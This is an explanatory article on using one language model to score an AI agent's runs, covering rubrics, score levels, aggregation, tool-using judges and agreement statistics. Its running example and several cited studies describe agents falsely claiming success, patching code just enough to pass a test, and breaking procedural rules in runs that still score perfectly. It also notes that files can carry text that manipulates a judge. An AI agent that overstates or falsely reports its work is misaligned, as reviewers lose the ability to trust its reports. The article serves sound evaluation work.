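# Scoring an AI agent's performance with a second AI model: how it works and how far the scores can be trusted

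## What it means for one model to score another's work

LLM-as-a-judge is an evaluation method in which one large language model (LLM) grades the work of another AI system. Developers first used it to grade chat answers and summaries, and now also use it to grade agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The grading model, called the judge, receives scoring instructions and a log of what the agent did, then returns scores, often with a written explanation.

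In an invented example, an online shop has a failing test in its payment code. The test refunds €10.00 over three equal items, but the code rounds each share to €3.33, so the refund is one cent short. An engineer asks an agent to fix the code and report what it did. The agent opens the same configuration file a dozen times, tries two changes that don't help, and then adds one cent to the last item of every three-item refund. It runs the payment test, which passes. It then reports, "Fixed the rounding error. The full test suite passes." The agent never ran the full suite, and a €9.00 refund over three items now comes out at €9.01.

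The record is the log of this run. It contains the engineer's request, the agent's messages, every tool call with its result, and the final report. Papers also call it a "transcript" or "trajectory". The judge reads the record and gives a separate score for each of several named qualities, called dimensions. Here they might be task completion, efficiency and honest reporting. The rubric is the set of written instructions for scoring. It may describe what each score level means or list criteria, which are single yes-or-no requirements such as "the report claims only tests that the agent ran".

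The wording of a criterion affects which runs match it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that curates benchmarks for agents, has a criterion named False Success Claim. It applies when the agent saw a positive sign that its work was correct and declared the task done, but the benchmark's checking program rejected the work. The payment run would not match, because its repair passed the check and its false sentence was about tests that the agent never ran.

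Testing how well a judge scores requires another verdict to compare with the judge's, called the reference label. For a criterion such as "the payment test passes", the label comes from running the test. For honest reporting, it usually comes from people who compare the agent's report with its tool calls, and they sometimes disagree. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts check the work of coding agents against written requirements, and any two of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts.

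### Why people use a judge

Human review is slow and expensive. The three experts in that experiment spent 86.5 hours on 55 fairly small development tasks, each attempted by three agents, and about a third of that time was spent settling their disagreements. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, their work would cost $1,297.50. An AI judge with tools did the same work in 118 minutes for $30.58. Fifteen dollars an hour is low for someone who can review machine-learning code, so the real cost gap was probably wider.

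The other reason is that a pass-or-fail test shows only whether a run ended in success. Two of the agents, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, each met about 29% of the requirements, but GPT-Pilot took 1,622 seconds per task on average and OpenHands took 362. OpenHands also cost more, at $6.38 against $3.92. Time and cost can be measured without a judge, but a person or a model has to read the record to find out whether opening the configuration file twelve times served a purpose.

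Luck and shortcuts are harder to catch. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents across benchmarks, used a model to search the records, and people then checked a sample of what it flagged. Some agents had succeeded by guessing or taking a shortcut. The search also showed that an agent shipped with the benchmark TAU-bench included real benchmark examples in its sample data. The researchers discovered this leak only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

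Reading the record of an agent's run does not always show why the agent succeeded. A log can show that it opened a source, but finding out whether the score depended on that source can take a controlled comparison. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents had access to the correct answer in one condition and to a matched wrong value in the same place in another. In one of the paper's settings, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct value, so a good part of the success depended on the planted answer.

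An agent's report of its own work can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies untrue claims in such reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent updated a form and its backend, got a passing build and wrote "All changes are in place", although the component it had changed did not cover the required workflow. The 69.3% is a share of the false claims, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false.

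*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models in one narrow situation, reporting on tasks in which a tool had failed. Under the baseline instructions, 22.8% of their responses claimed a success that had not happened. For the first three models, the rate ranged from close to zero, when the prompt was neutral or merely urgent, to 85.0% in what the study calls forced-choice scenarios. Developers have begun to track the problem too. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models (reports published with a release) include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours.

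### When a program is the better scorer

Code should score whatever it can. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes checks written in code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, whereas a judge costs more, varies from one run to the next and needs calibration against people. Code can check whether the payment test passes. It can also check whether a flight was booked, because the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, not whether the agent ended with "Your flight has been booked".

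A judge that has only the record will struggle to answer that second question. The log may leave out the final state of a file or database, as *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out. Confident wording also misled judges regardless of the actual outcome, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). That paper studies "false success", where the agent claims completion but the environment shows failure, and separates it from "corrupt success", where the check passes although the agent did the wrong thing. The payment run is closer to corrupt success.

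Scoring programs can also be wrong. Anthropic cites a task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench that asked for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests assumed a particular one, so a competent agent could fail. In another benchmark, the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the user a better result, but the check marked the run as a failure. Evaluations of coding agents therefore usually combine tests for correctness with a judge that uses a rubric to score the quality of the code.

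Better tests would not make all this reading unnecessary. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that agents solve complex tasks in ways their evaluators did not anticipate, so no check written beforehand covers everything. In the payment case, the engineer ought to write a second test with a €9.00 refund, which would catch the stray cent but not the false sentence about the full test suite.

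### From chat answers to agent records

Model judges date from 2023. In March of that year, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.514, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This was the best result at the time, but the scores still matched human ratings only loosely. In June, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 choose between pairs of chat answers. It agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. In October 2024, Zhuge and colleagues extended the method to agents with a judge that could open the files an agent had produced. It matched the experts' consensus on about 90% of verdicts, against about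 70% for a judge without those tools. Such rates overstate a judge's skill when most requirements fail. The judge without tools reached 84% on the weakest agent, where "no" was nearly always correct. In *JudgeBench*, published the same month, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.57% on difficult pairs of answers, not far above guessing.

Those 2023 results are out of date, because developers have since replaced the models several times. They also concern short texts that a person can read in a minute. Many newer judges gather evidence before scoring, by rereading files, querying a database or running a step again. So far the benefit is uneven. You et al. compared five such judges with models trained to reason about and score answers. On one benchmark only one of the five was clearly ahead, and on another the best of them did no better than the strongest ordinary models. But these benchmarks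 are a poor test of how much tools help with an agent's record, because they consist of fixed pairs of responses, with little outside the text for a tool to find.

### Three forms of judging

The three early studies also happen to represent the three forms that judging takes.

Zheng and colleagues mainly had the judge choose between two outputs. Given two agents' repairs of the payment code, the judge names the better one or declares a tie. Direct comparison can reveal differences too small to change a score. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, with ten agents making 45 pairs for every task, and the order of presentation affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65.0% of cases. Their remedy was to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only when both verdicts agreed. Choosing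 the better repair also doesn't establish that it is good, since both repairs may come with a false report.

A numeric score needs only one piece of work. The payment run might get 2 out of 5 for efficiency, and the engineer can set that beside the score of last month's version. This makes the form attractive for tracking progress and also fragile, because absolute scores are likely to move more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. Judges can also crowd onto one number. Liu and colleagues found that a single digit, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated and that models kept returning whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. They therefore took an average over the scale, weighting each possible score *s* by the probability *p*(*s*) that the model assigned to it:

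score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

A judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 thus gives 3.4.

In the third form, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that this removes the problem of order and the need to calibrate a numeric scale. If the criterion is "Did the agent run the full test suite before it claimed that the suite passes?", another reader can check the answer against the record. The difficulty is then in writing the criteria and combining the verdicts. A rubric can also mix forms. The scoring software that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe in *Autorubric* accepts yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories in one rubric. It lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which is useful when the record lacks the evidence.

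With any of these forms, the judge can also receive a known correct solution. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. In the payment case, the reference solution would be a repair that a senior engineer had already approved.

### Reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is perfectly reliable, because someone who steps on it five times gets the same number each time. Its reading is not a valid measure of that person's weight, but it works well for checking whether they have lost weight since last month, because both readings are three kilos too high and the error cancels out.

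A judge's reliability is how consistently it gives the same score to the same work. Validity is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended quality. Validity depends on how the score is used, so a judge may be good enough for ranking two agents but useless for determining whether either is safe to deploy.

Suppose a judge reads the payment record ten times and gives honest reporting 5 out of 5 each time because the report sounds confident. The scores have perfect reliability, but they measure tone rather than honesty. Unlike the error of a weighing scale that always reads too high by the same amount, this error can't be corrected by subtracting a fixed amount. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they kept the plain prompt for their main experiments, partly because of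 the cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Poor reliability still limits validity, because if ten scores for the same record range from 1 to 5, no single score is good evidence of how the agent performed.

### Shared lineage

A judge and an agent share a lineage when they are the same model, when they belong to the same model family, or when one learned from the other's outputs or verdicts. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and that how to measure this relation is still an open question. Shared lineage matters because a judge may favour work that resembles its own, which researchers call self-preference, or may miss the same mistakes the agent missed. Either would raise the scores without any improvement in the work,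 and scoring the record again would not reveal the problem, because the judge would have the same bias each time.

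## From an agent's record to scores on several dimensions

To get scores from a record, a developer decides what the judge reads, which dimensions it scores, what each score level means, how many calls to make and how to combine the results. These decisions affect the final number, so two developers can score the same run differently without either making a mistake.

### What the judge reads

Showing the judge only the final answer costs the least. For the payment run, the judge would see two sentences about a fixed rounding error and a passing test suite, which aren't enough to score efficiency or honesty. A program that checks the outcome gives firmer evidence but still doesn't examine the steps the agent took. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at 58 runs by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database and the agent's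 closing message. In 48 of those runs (83%), the agent broke at least one rule about procedure. Some of these rules are minor. In 128 of the study's 140 Claude runs, the agent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, though doing so need not affect the outcome.

A full log takes more computation to read, and a long one may not fit in the judge's input. Microsoft's *Grader*, the model judge in a tool for testing agents, keeps the beginning and end of a long log and drops the middle. In the payment run, the agent opened the configuration file a dozen times in the middle of the log, and any run of the full test suite would have appeared there too. A judge with the shortened log could overrate the agent's efficiency and couldn't tell whether the claim about the test suite was true.

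Developers may also withhold information from the judge on purpose. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), the judge received the request, the visible interaction and the tool-call arguments, but not the agent's hidden reasoning or the label of the experimental condition. Without the label, the judge can't mark a run as unsafe just because it came from a condition that the researchers expected to produce unsafe runs.

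Some evidence never appears in the log. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to a mailing group, as asked. The log looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the company, which only the membership list would show.

One experiment tested how much a judge can learn from what an agent leaves behind, such as files or a browser profile. The judge model and the definitions of harm stayed the same, and only the evidence changed. A log judge read the record of the run, while a state judge used read-only tools to inspect what the agent had left behind, without seeing the log. In 127 harmful runs on which both gave a verdict, the log judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge caught 78%. Counting a run as harmful whenever either judge flagged it raised the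 figure to 86%.

Setia and colleagues gave one judge both kinds of evidence on 150 of the runs. It looked up evidence an average of 7.4 times per run, compared with 18.5 for the state judge, and missed more harms. It may have relied on the log's account and stopped checking, though the experiment doesn't establish why. The drawback of keeping two separate judges is false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, the log judge raised 6 and the state judge 14, so flagging a run whenever either judge reports harm would produce at least 14. The state judge also cost about $0.51 per run with GPT-4.1, although using a DeepSeek model reduced that to less than $0.04.

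More evidence doesn't help when the judge applies a rule badly. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, tested a judge that received the full transcript and the grading program's source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the benchmark's combined system of programs and judges had found. When it also received the servers' audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The combined system caught these violations by comparing tool calls with a list of forbidden actions. The sample is small, but the result supports using code to check rules that have an exact condition.

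### Judges that open files and run code

A judge with tools works in a loop. In the account by You and colleagues, it chooses a check, adds the result to the information it already has, and then either runs another check or gives its verdict. For the payment run, it might open the changed code, try the €9.00 refund, find the stray cent and lower the score for task completion. A judge that only reads the log could flag a possible error but would have to do the arithmetic itself.

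Some of these judges follow a fixed list of checks, which makes their work easy to repeat. Others choose each check based on the result of the last one, so they can follow up on something unexpected, but they vary more between runs. Among 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues examined, running code and searching were the most common uses of tools.

Giving the judge tools introduces new errors. The judge may check the wrong claim or misread a result, and its verdict will still look well supported because it comes with evidence. A file may contain text that manipulates the judge. Running the agent's code again can also have side effects. For example, testing a refund function could issue real refunds. Read-only access prevents this but rules out some useful tests, so a developer would do better to let the judge run code in a disposable copy of the system.

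A judge that examines the final state can also miss problems. In one run that Setia and colleagues studied, the agent had deleted documents, but the state judge could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another, the harm had not yet taken effect when the judge checked. A snapshot from before the run would let the judge detect the deletion, but not the delayed harm.

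The criteria also limit what a judge with tools will look for. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) argues that DevAI, the benchmark on which Zhuge and colleagues tested their judge, mainly tests whether programs run and produce output in the right format, and does little to measure overall engineering quality.

### Choosing and defining the dimensions

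The simplest approach is to use the same dimensions for every task. Microsoft uses task completion, correctness and quality unless the developer supplies others. For the payment run, these dimensions leave out efficiency, and it is unclear which score should reflect the false sentence about the test suite. That sentence might lower correctness, but only if the judge treats the agent's report as part of the output.

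A good definition therefore states what a dimension excludes. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) instructs its completion judge to score how fully the agent achieved the goal and to ignore safety, policy compliance, tool-use quality and "process style". Such a judge could give the payment run a fair score for its repair without also penalizing the dozen visits to the configuration file.

Rao and Callison-Burch take three rules for writing criteria from research on school and university grading. A criterion should cover only one quality, describe behaviour a reader can observe, and match what the developer wants to measure. "The report is honest and clear" fails the first rule because a report can be clear without being honest, as the payment agent's is. "The agent communicates responsibly" fails the second. "Every test that the report mentions appears in the log with the stated result"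 passes both and is a reasonable test of honesty, although an agent could still mislead by leaving something out.

Criteria add little to the cost because they take only a few more lines in the prompt. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), adding criteria raised a judge's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Criteria with eight repeated scorings reached 83.6% at 5.3 times the original cost. A combination that added calibration and a second model was less accurate, at 82.6%, and cost more, at 6.8 times the original.

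Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric combines yes-or-no criteria by weight and lets a criterion carry a penalty. The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria minus the triggered penalties, divided by the total positive weight, and the software then limits the result to between 0 and 1:

score = (weight earned − penalties) / total positive weight

Suppose the payment rubric gives 10 points for passing the payment test, 6 for a repair that works with other amounts and 4 for avoiding repeated steps. It deducts 8 points if the agent claims to have run a test that it didn't run. The run earns 10 and loses 8, so it scores 2/20, or 0.10. Without the deduction, it would have scored 0.50.

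By default, Autorubric skips criteria that the judge can't assess and removes their weight from the total. If another run earns the 10 points and the 4 points, incurs no penalty, and leaves no evidence for the 6-point criterion about other amounts, it scores 14/14. Counting the missing criterion as zero would give 14/20, or 0.70. Skipping is fair when the log is incomplete through no fault of the agent, but it rewards an agent for leaving out evidence.

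Developers can use a fixed rubric for all tasks or write one for each task. They need to write and test a fixed rubric only once, and a score of 4 for efficiency means roughly the same thing from task to task. But its wording has to be general, and "used tools well" means something different when an agent books a hotel than when it repairs payment code. A task-specific rubric can mention details such as the €9.00 refund. However, if one task's rubric scores recovery from errors and another's scores formatting, the average over both doesn't measure any single quality.

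A sensible compromise is to keep the dimensions fixed and write separate criteria under them for each task. Claw-Eval does something close to this. It scores every task on completion, safety and robustness (recovery from failed tool calls), and people checked its 2,159 criteria, about seven per task. Checking that many by hand is a lot of work for a team that adds new tasks every week.

### Describing the score levels

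If a rubric specifies only a scale from 1 to 5, the judge has to decide what a 3 means. The completion judge in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* has descriptions for five levels between 0 and 1. A score of 0.75 means mostly complete with minor details missing, and 0.5 means that important required work is missing. These descriptions help, but someone still has to decide whether a refund that is one cent too high is a minor detail. For a payment system it isn't, and the rubric should specify that.

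Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge model on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, using reference labels that also came from a language model. The judge matched the label on 87% of yes-or-no verdicts about factual accuracy but on only 38 to 58% of ratings on ordered scales, although 85 to 93% of those ratings were within one level of the label. Part of the gap exists because a scale has more possible wrong answers, and the test had only one yes-or-no criterion. Still, a difference between 3 and 4 on a single run deserves little weight.

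Scored examples can show the judge where the boundaries between scores lie. On students' chemistry answers, five examples per criterion raised the accuracy of Autorubric's judge from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse. In the chatbot test, the choice of judge model affected agreement far more than such settings did. With default settings, exact agreement was 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 51.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the examples changed agreement by less than three percentage points for each model. None of this evidence comes from agent records, which can be very long, making good examples harder to provide.

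The method used to convert a score can change whether a run passes. Microsoft converts scores to a range from 0 to 1 and sets the default pass mark at 0.5, which its documentation equates with about 3 out of 5. That is correct if 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. But the documentation's sample results show scores divided by five, so 4.2 becomes 0.84 and the pass mark corresponds to 2.5 out of 5. A run that scored 2.7 would fail under the first method and pass under the second.

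### Evidence, and the number of calls

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the score can't have influenced the score. Autorubric's default prompt asks for the verdict first and then a sentence or two citing specific text, and the completion judge above uses the same order. A model that reasons before it answers may have weighed the evidence anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch find the evidence mixed on whether such reasoning helps, and they warn that a judge's explanation may be a justification produced afterwards.

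Asking for quotations from the log is useful whatever the order, because a short program can easily check that the quoted words occur there and so catch invented evidence. The program can't check that the words support the verdict. In the payment case, a judge might accurately quote "The full test suite passes" as proof that the suite passed, although that sentence only claims it did.

The judge can score all dimensions in one call or use a separate call for each. Under Microsoft's formula, scoring five runs of each of five tasks takes 25 calls if one call covers the whole rubric, or 100 if each of four dimensions has its own call. Each separate call includes the log again, although storing the shared part of the prompt for reuse can reduce the cost.

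Separate calls are meant to stop the scores from influencing one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main experiments for this reason, citing research on human raters and related effects in models. The concern is halo, where a general impression pulls all the scores together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found halo in essay scores, though no more than in the most affected human rater. Separate calls can't remove halo completely, because the judge still reads the whole log and may form a general impression. Autorubric's prompt therefore also includes an instruction to ignore the overall quality of the work.

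Separate judges can also use different evidence for each dimension. *Workerville* (2026), a study of agent safety, uses three judges. One decides whether information crossed an authorisation boundary, and another decides whether the agent's work departed from what the human asked for. Each judge returns a verdict, a reason with evidence from the agent's actions, and a count of the relevant events. Past cases that humans have reviewed serve as examples for the judges.

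### From steps to a run

Some judges score the run as a whole, while others score every step. Scoring each step shows which ones went wrong but requires a rule for combining the scores. Suppose a run has 20 steps, and on honesty 19 of them get 5 and one gets 1 for a false statement. The ordinary mean is 4.8, so the false statement barely lowers the score. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the twentieth root, is 4.6, and the minimum is 1.

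Using the lowest step score for the whole run seems right for honesty and safety, where one bad step can ruin a run, but it also means that one mistake by the judge can determine the result. If the judge wrongly gives a very low score to 1% of good steps, and these errors are independent, about 18% of faultless 20-step runs will get a very low score. A person should read the lowest-scoring step before anyone acts on the result.

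Scoring each step separately doesn't work well for efficiency, because the judge can't see how often the agent has repeated a step. It was reasonable for the payment agent to open the configuration file once, and perhaps twice, but a judge that sees only the twelfth time can't tell that the agent had already opened it eleven times.

### AdaRubric

*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) automates both the writing of task-specific rubrics and the scoring of steps. The system first prompts a language model with the task description to produce five dimensions that don't overlap, a weight for each, and a description of each of the five score levels. A 1 means "broken", a 3 "acceptable" and a 5 "exemplary". A program then checks that the names of the dimensions differ enough, that the weights add up to 1 and that every level has a description. If the rubric fails these checks, the model tries once more, and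 if that also fails, the system uses a template. Tasks of the same type share a rubric, which saves money.

For a hotel booking, the system produced these dimensions:

- search precision (weight 0.25)
- form completion (0.25)
- error recovery (0.20)
- confirmation of the booking (0.20)
- avoiding unnecessary actions (0.10)

The list is sensible, but it has no dimension for whether the agent reported its work truthfully. A developer who cares about honesty would have to add one to every generated rubric.

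In the second stage, the judge looks at each step once for every dimension. It returns a score from 1 to 5 and a confidence from 0 to 1, which expresses how far the step bears on that dimension. A step in which the agent only thinks gets low confidence for the accuracy of its tool use. The system then combines the steps:

dimension score = Σ (score × confidence × step weight) / Σ (step weight)

Later steps weigh more, and with the default setting the last step has about 1.65 times the weight of the first.

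The printed formula is flawed because it doesn't divide by the total confidence, so low-confidence steps pull the score down. Suppose only the last of four steps concerns honesty and it gets a 5 with confidence 1, while the other three each get a 3 with confidence 0.1. With equal step weights, the result is (5 + 0.9)/4, or about 1.5, even though the only relevant step was perfect. Ding's mathematical appendix does divide by the total confidence, which gives 5.9/1.3, or about 4.5. This is surely the intended version, but anyone who builds on the method should check which one their code uses.

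The third stage filters out any run that scores below a minimum on any dimension, 2.5 by default, however high its overall score. Ding uses the remaining runs to train agents on pairs of better and worse examples. Without the filter, an agent would learn to repeat a serious failure if the run containing it had high scores on other dimensions.

Three experts ranked 300 pairs of runs from each of three agent benchmarks. On web tasks from the benchmark WebArena, the full system's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.74 without the filter and 0.64 for GPT-4 without a rubric. The filter removes runs but doesn't change the scores of those that remain, so some of the full system's gain over GPT-4 may come from measuring the correlation on easier cases.

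Another comparison, which kept the judge model and the filter the same, gives stronger support for task-specific dimensions. A generic rubric reached 0.51, a template written for the domain 0.65, and the generated rubric 0.72, or 0.79 with confidence weighting. The comparison did not include expert-designed rubrics. Five specialists who rated the rubrics themselves gave the generated ones 4.3 out of 5 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, against 4.6 and 4.5 for expert-designed ones.

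The training results are the most convincing because they depend on whether the trained agent completes the benchmark's tasks, not on the judge's scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, completed 12.3% of WebArena tasks before training. It reached 21.7% after training on unfiltered pairs, 24.0% when the pairs were filtered by a minimum overall score, and 27.8% when they were filtered by a minimum score on every dimension, although that last filter kept only 61.5% of the pairs. These models are now well behind the best, and a stronger judge may gain less from a generated rubric.

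The method is expensive because it requires many model calls. A web task with eight steps and five dimensions takes 40, so the 25 runs in the earlier example would need 1,000, plus those that generate the rubrics. Each evaluation prompt also contains only one step, so a judge that reads the payment agent's last message can't check whether the agent ran the full test suite. Ding examined 50 cases in which the system and the experts disagreed, and 32% involved long tasks where the system gave credit for partial progress although the outcome was all or nothing.

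### Combining the dimensions

Suppose a developer gives completion a weight of 0.4 and gives efficiency, tool use and honest reporting 0.2 each. On one task, Agent A scores 5 for completion, 4 for efficiency, 5 for tool use and 1 for honest reporting. Agent B scores 4 on all four.

A: 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.0

B: 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.0

The two are equal, although A misreported its work, because one extra point for completion and one for tool use made up for three lost points on honesty. The weights imply this exchange, but few developers would agree to it if asked directly.

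| Way of combining the scores | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted mean with a minimum of 3 for honesty | Rejected | 4.0 |

Changing the weights is a weak remedy. If the weight on honesty rises to 0.3 and the weight on completion falls to 0.3, A's score drops to 3.6 and B's stays at 4.0. But an agent could still make up for a false report by scoring higher on other dimensions, and a developer who already knows the scores can choose weights that favour either agent.

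A minimum threshold prevents high scores on other dimensions from making up for a serious failure on one. Claw-Eval builds one into its formula by multiplying the rest of the score by a safety value, which becomes 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action. But a small error near the threshold has a large effect. If the passing score is 3 and the judge gives a 2 where a 3 was right, a good run fails. Thresholds therefore work best for a few serious failures that the judge, or preferably a program, can recognise reliably.

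Ding claims to prove that no minimum on the overall score could have the same effect. The proof assumes the other scores can rise without limit, but on this scale they stop at 5. With the weights above, a run that scores 1 for honesty can reach at most 4.2 overall, so an overall minimum of 4.3 would exclude it. That minimum would also exclude B, which did nothing wrong, so a separate minimum for honesty is still the better choice.

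Reporting all four scores avoids having to choose weights, and readers can see that A is more capable and B more trustworthy. But they still have to decide which agent to use, and the list becomes hard to read with ten agents and eight dimensions. For most purposes, the best report would show the full list, set minimum scores for honesty and safety, and give a weighted mean only for the runs that meet them, along with the number that failed.

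### From runs to an average for the agent

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so developers usually run each task several times. Averaging the scores from these runs can hide a failure, just as averaging across dimensions can. Honesty scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 have a mean of 4.0, which is above a minimum of 3. To catch the run that scored 1, the developer has to apply the minimum to each run before averaging.

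Ye and colleagues report how often an agent passes a task at least once in three attempts and how often it passes all three times. On the text-based tasks in Claw-Eval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 82.9% of tasks at least once, but Sonnet passed 67.8% all three times and Gemini 57.8%. The rate of passing all three times is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both how often a run contains any violation and the steps at which violations occur, because an agent can look safe on average and still fail badly in rare cases.

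Missing verdicts also affect the average. If Microsoft's judge still fails after its retries, perhaps because of a network problem, the run gets a 0. Four runs at 0.80 and one such failure average 0.64, so a fault in the judge lowers the agent's score. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* instead leaves a run out of its rate of unsafe behaviour if the judge couldn't settle the question and found no violation. That is fairer to the agent, but if the unclear runs are the riskier ones, the rate will be too low. The study therefore also tracks how many runs received a verdict under each condition.

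## How often judges read an agent's work correctly

Researchers test a judge by having people label agents' work and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. Judges come close to human accuracy when grading research reports but are poor at detecting the unwanted side effects of web agents' actions. The results depend on how a study measures agreement, and the simplest measure, the percentage of matching verdicts, can make a weak judge look good.

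### Why raw agreement misleads

In an invented example, a person and a judge check the same 100 criteria, and the person's verdicts serve as the reference labels.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 82 | 3 | 85 |
| Person: not met | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 82 + 7 = 89 of the 100 criteria, so raw agreement is 89%. But the person found 15 failures, and the judge passed 8 of them. A judge that marked every criterion "met" would still agree with the person 85% of the time.

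Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The person says "met" for 85% of the criteria and the judge for 90%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "met" on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of criteria and both would say "not met" on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, so they would agree on 78% by chance. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.50

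Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that always says "met" gets 0.

Many studies report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, here 82 of 90, or 91%. Recall is the share of the met criteria that the judge marks "met", here 82 of 85, or 96%. Both are high, although the judge identified only 7 of the 15 failures, or 47%. Balanced accuracy averages the 96% and the 47%, giving 72%. A judge that marked every criterion "met" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

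The same problem occurs in real tests. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges on 292 runs by web agents, 19 of which had unintended side effects. One judge, a small model called Kev-4B, never gave a side effect a probability above 0.5, the threshold for reporting one. It therefore missed all 19 but still agreed with the experts on about 93% of the runs.

Kappa also needs careful interpretation because it depends on how common failures are. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement on criteria for reasoning answers, almost the same as in the invented example, but a kappa of 0.76. Those figures imply a chance agreement of only about 55%, so verdicts were less likely to match by luck than in the example. The result also depends on how a study treats unclear cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 for a judge that checked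 whether agents had reached their subgoals, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge.

### Research reports and coding records

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 instances, each with one piece of an agent's work, one yes-or-no criterion and a human label. In 1,615 instances, the work is a long research report, and the judge sees the question and the finished report but not the search behind it. In the other 843, the judge reads the full record of a coding agent's work.

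| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Median of the 18 judges | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges are about as accurate as the annotators, but on coding records the typical judge is 11 points behind them. Raw agreement would have made this gap look much smaller. The final labels mark 698 of the 843 coding criteria as met, so a judge that marked every coding criterion as met would agree with 83% of the labels.

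The human figures come from two groups that labelled everything separately. They disagreed on roughly 10% of the criteria, and the researchers rechecked those cases before setting the final labels. Where the groups agreed, their shared verdict became the final label, so the comparison favours the people. Even so, GPT-5.4's score on coding records fell between the two groups' scores of 86.2 and 94.8.

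Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of RuVerBench's original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date to check it against. A rubric that a developer writes in a hurry probably contains more such criteria than RuVerBench does.

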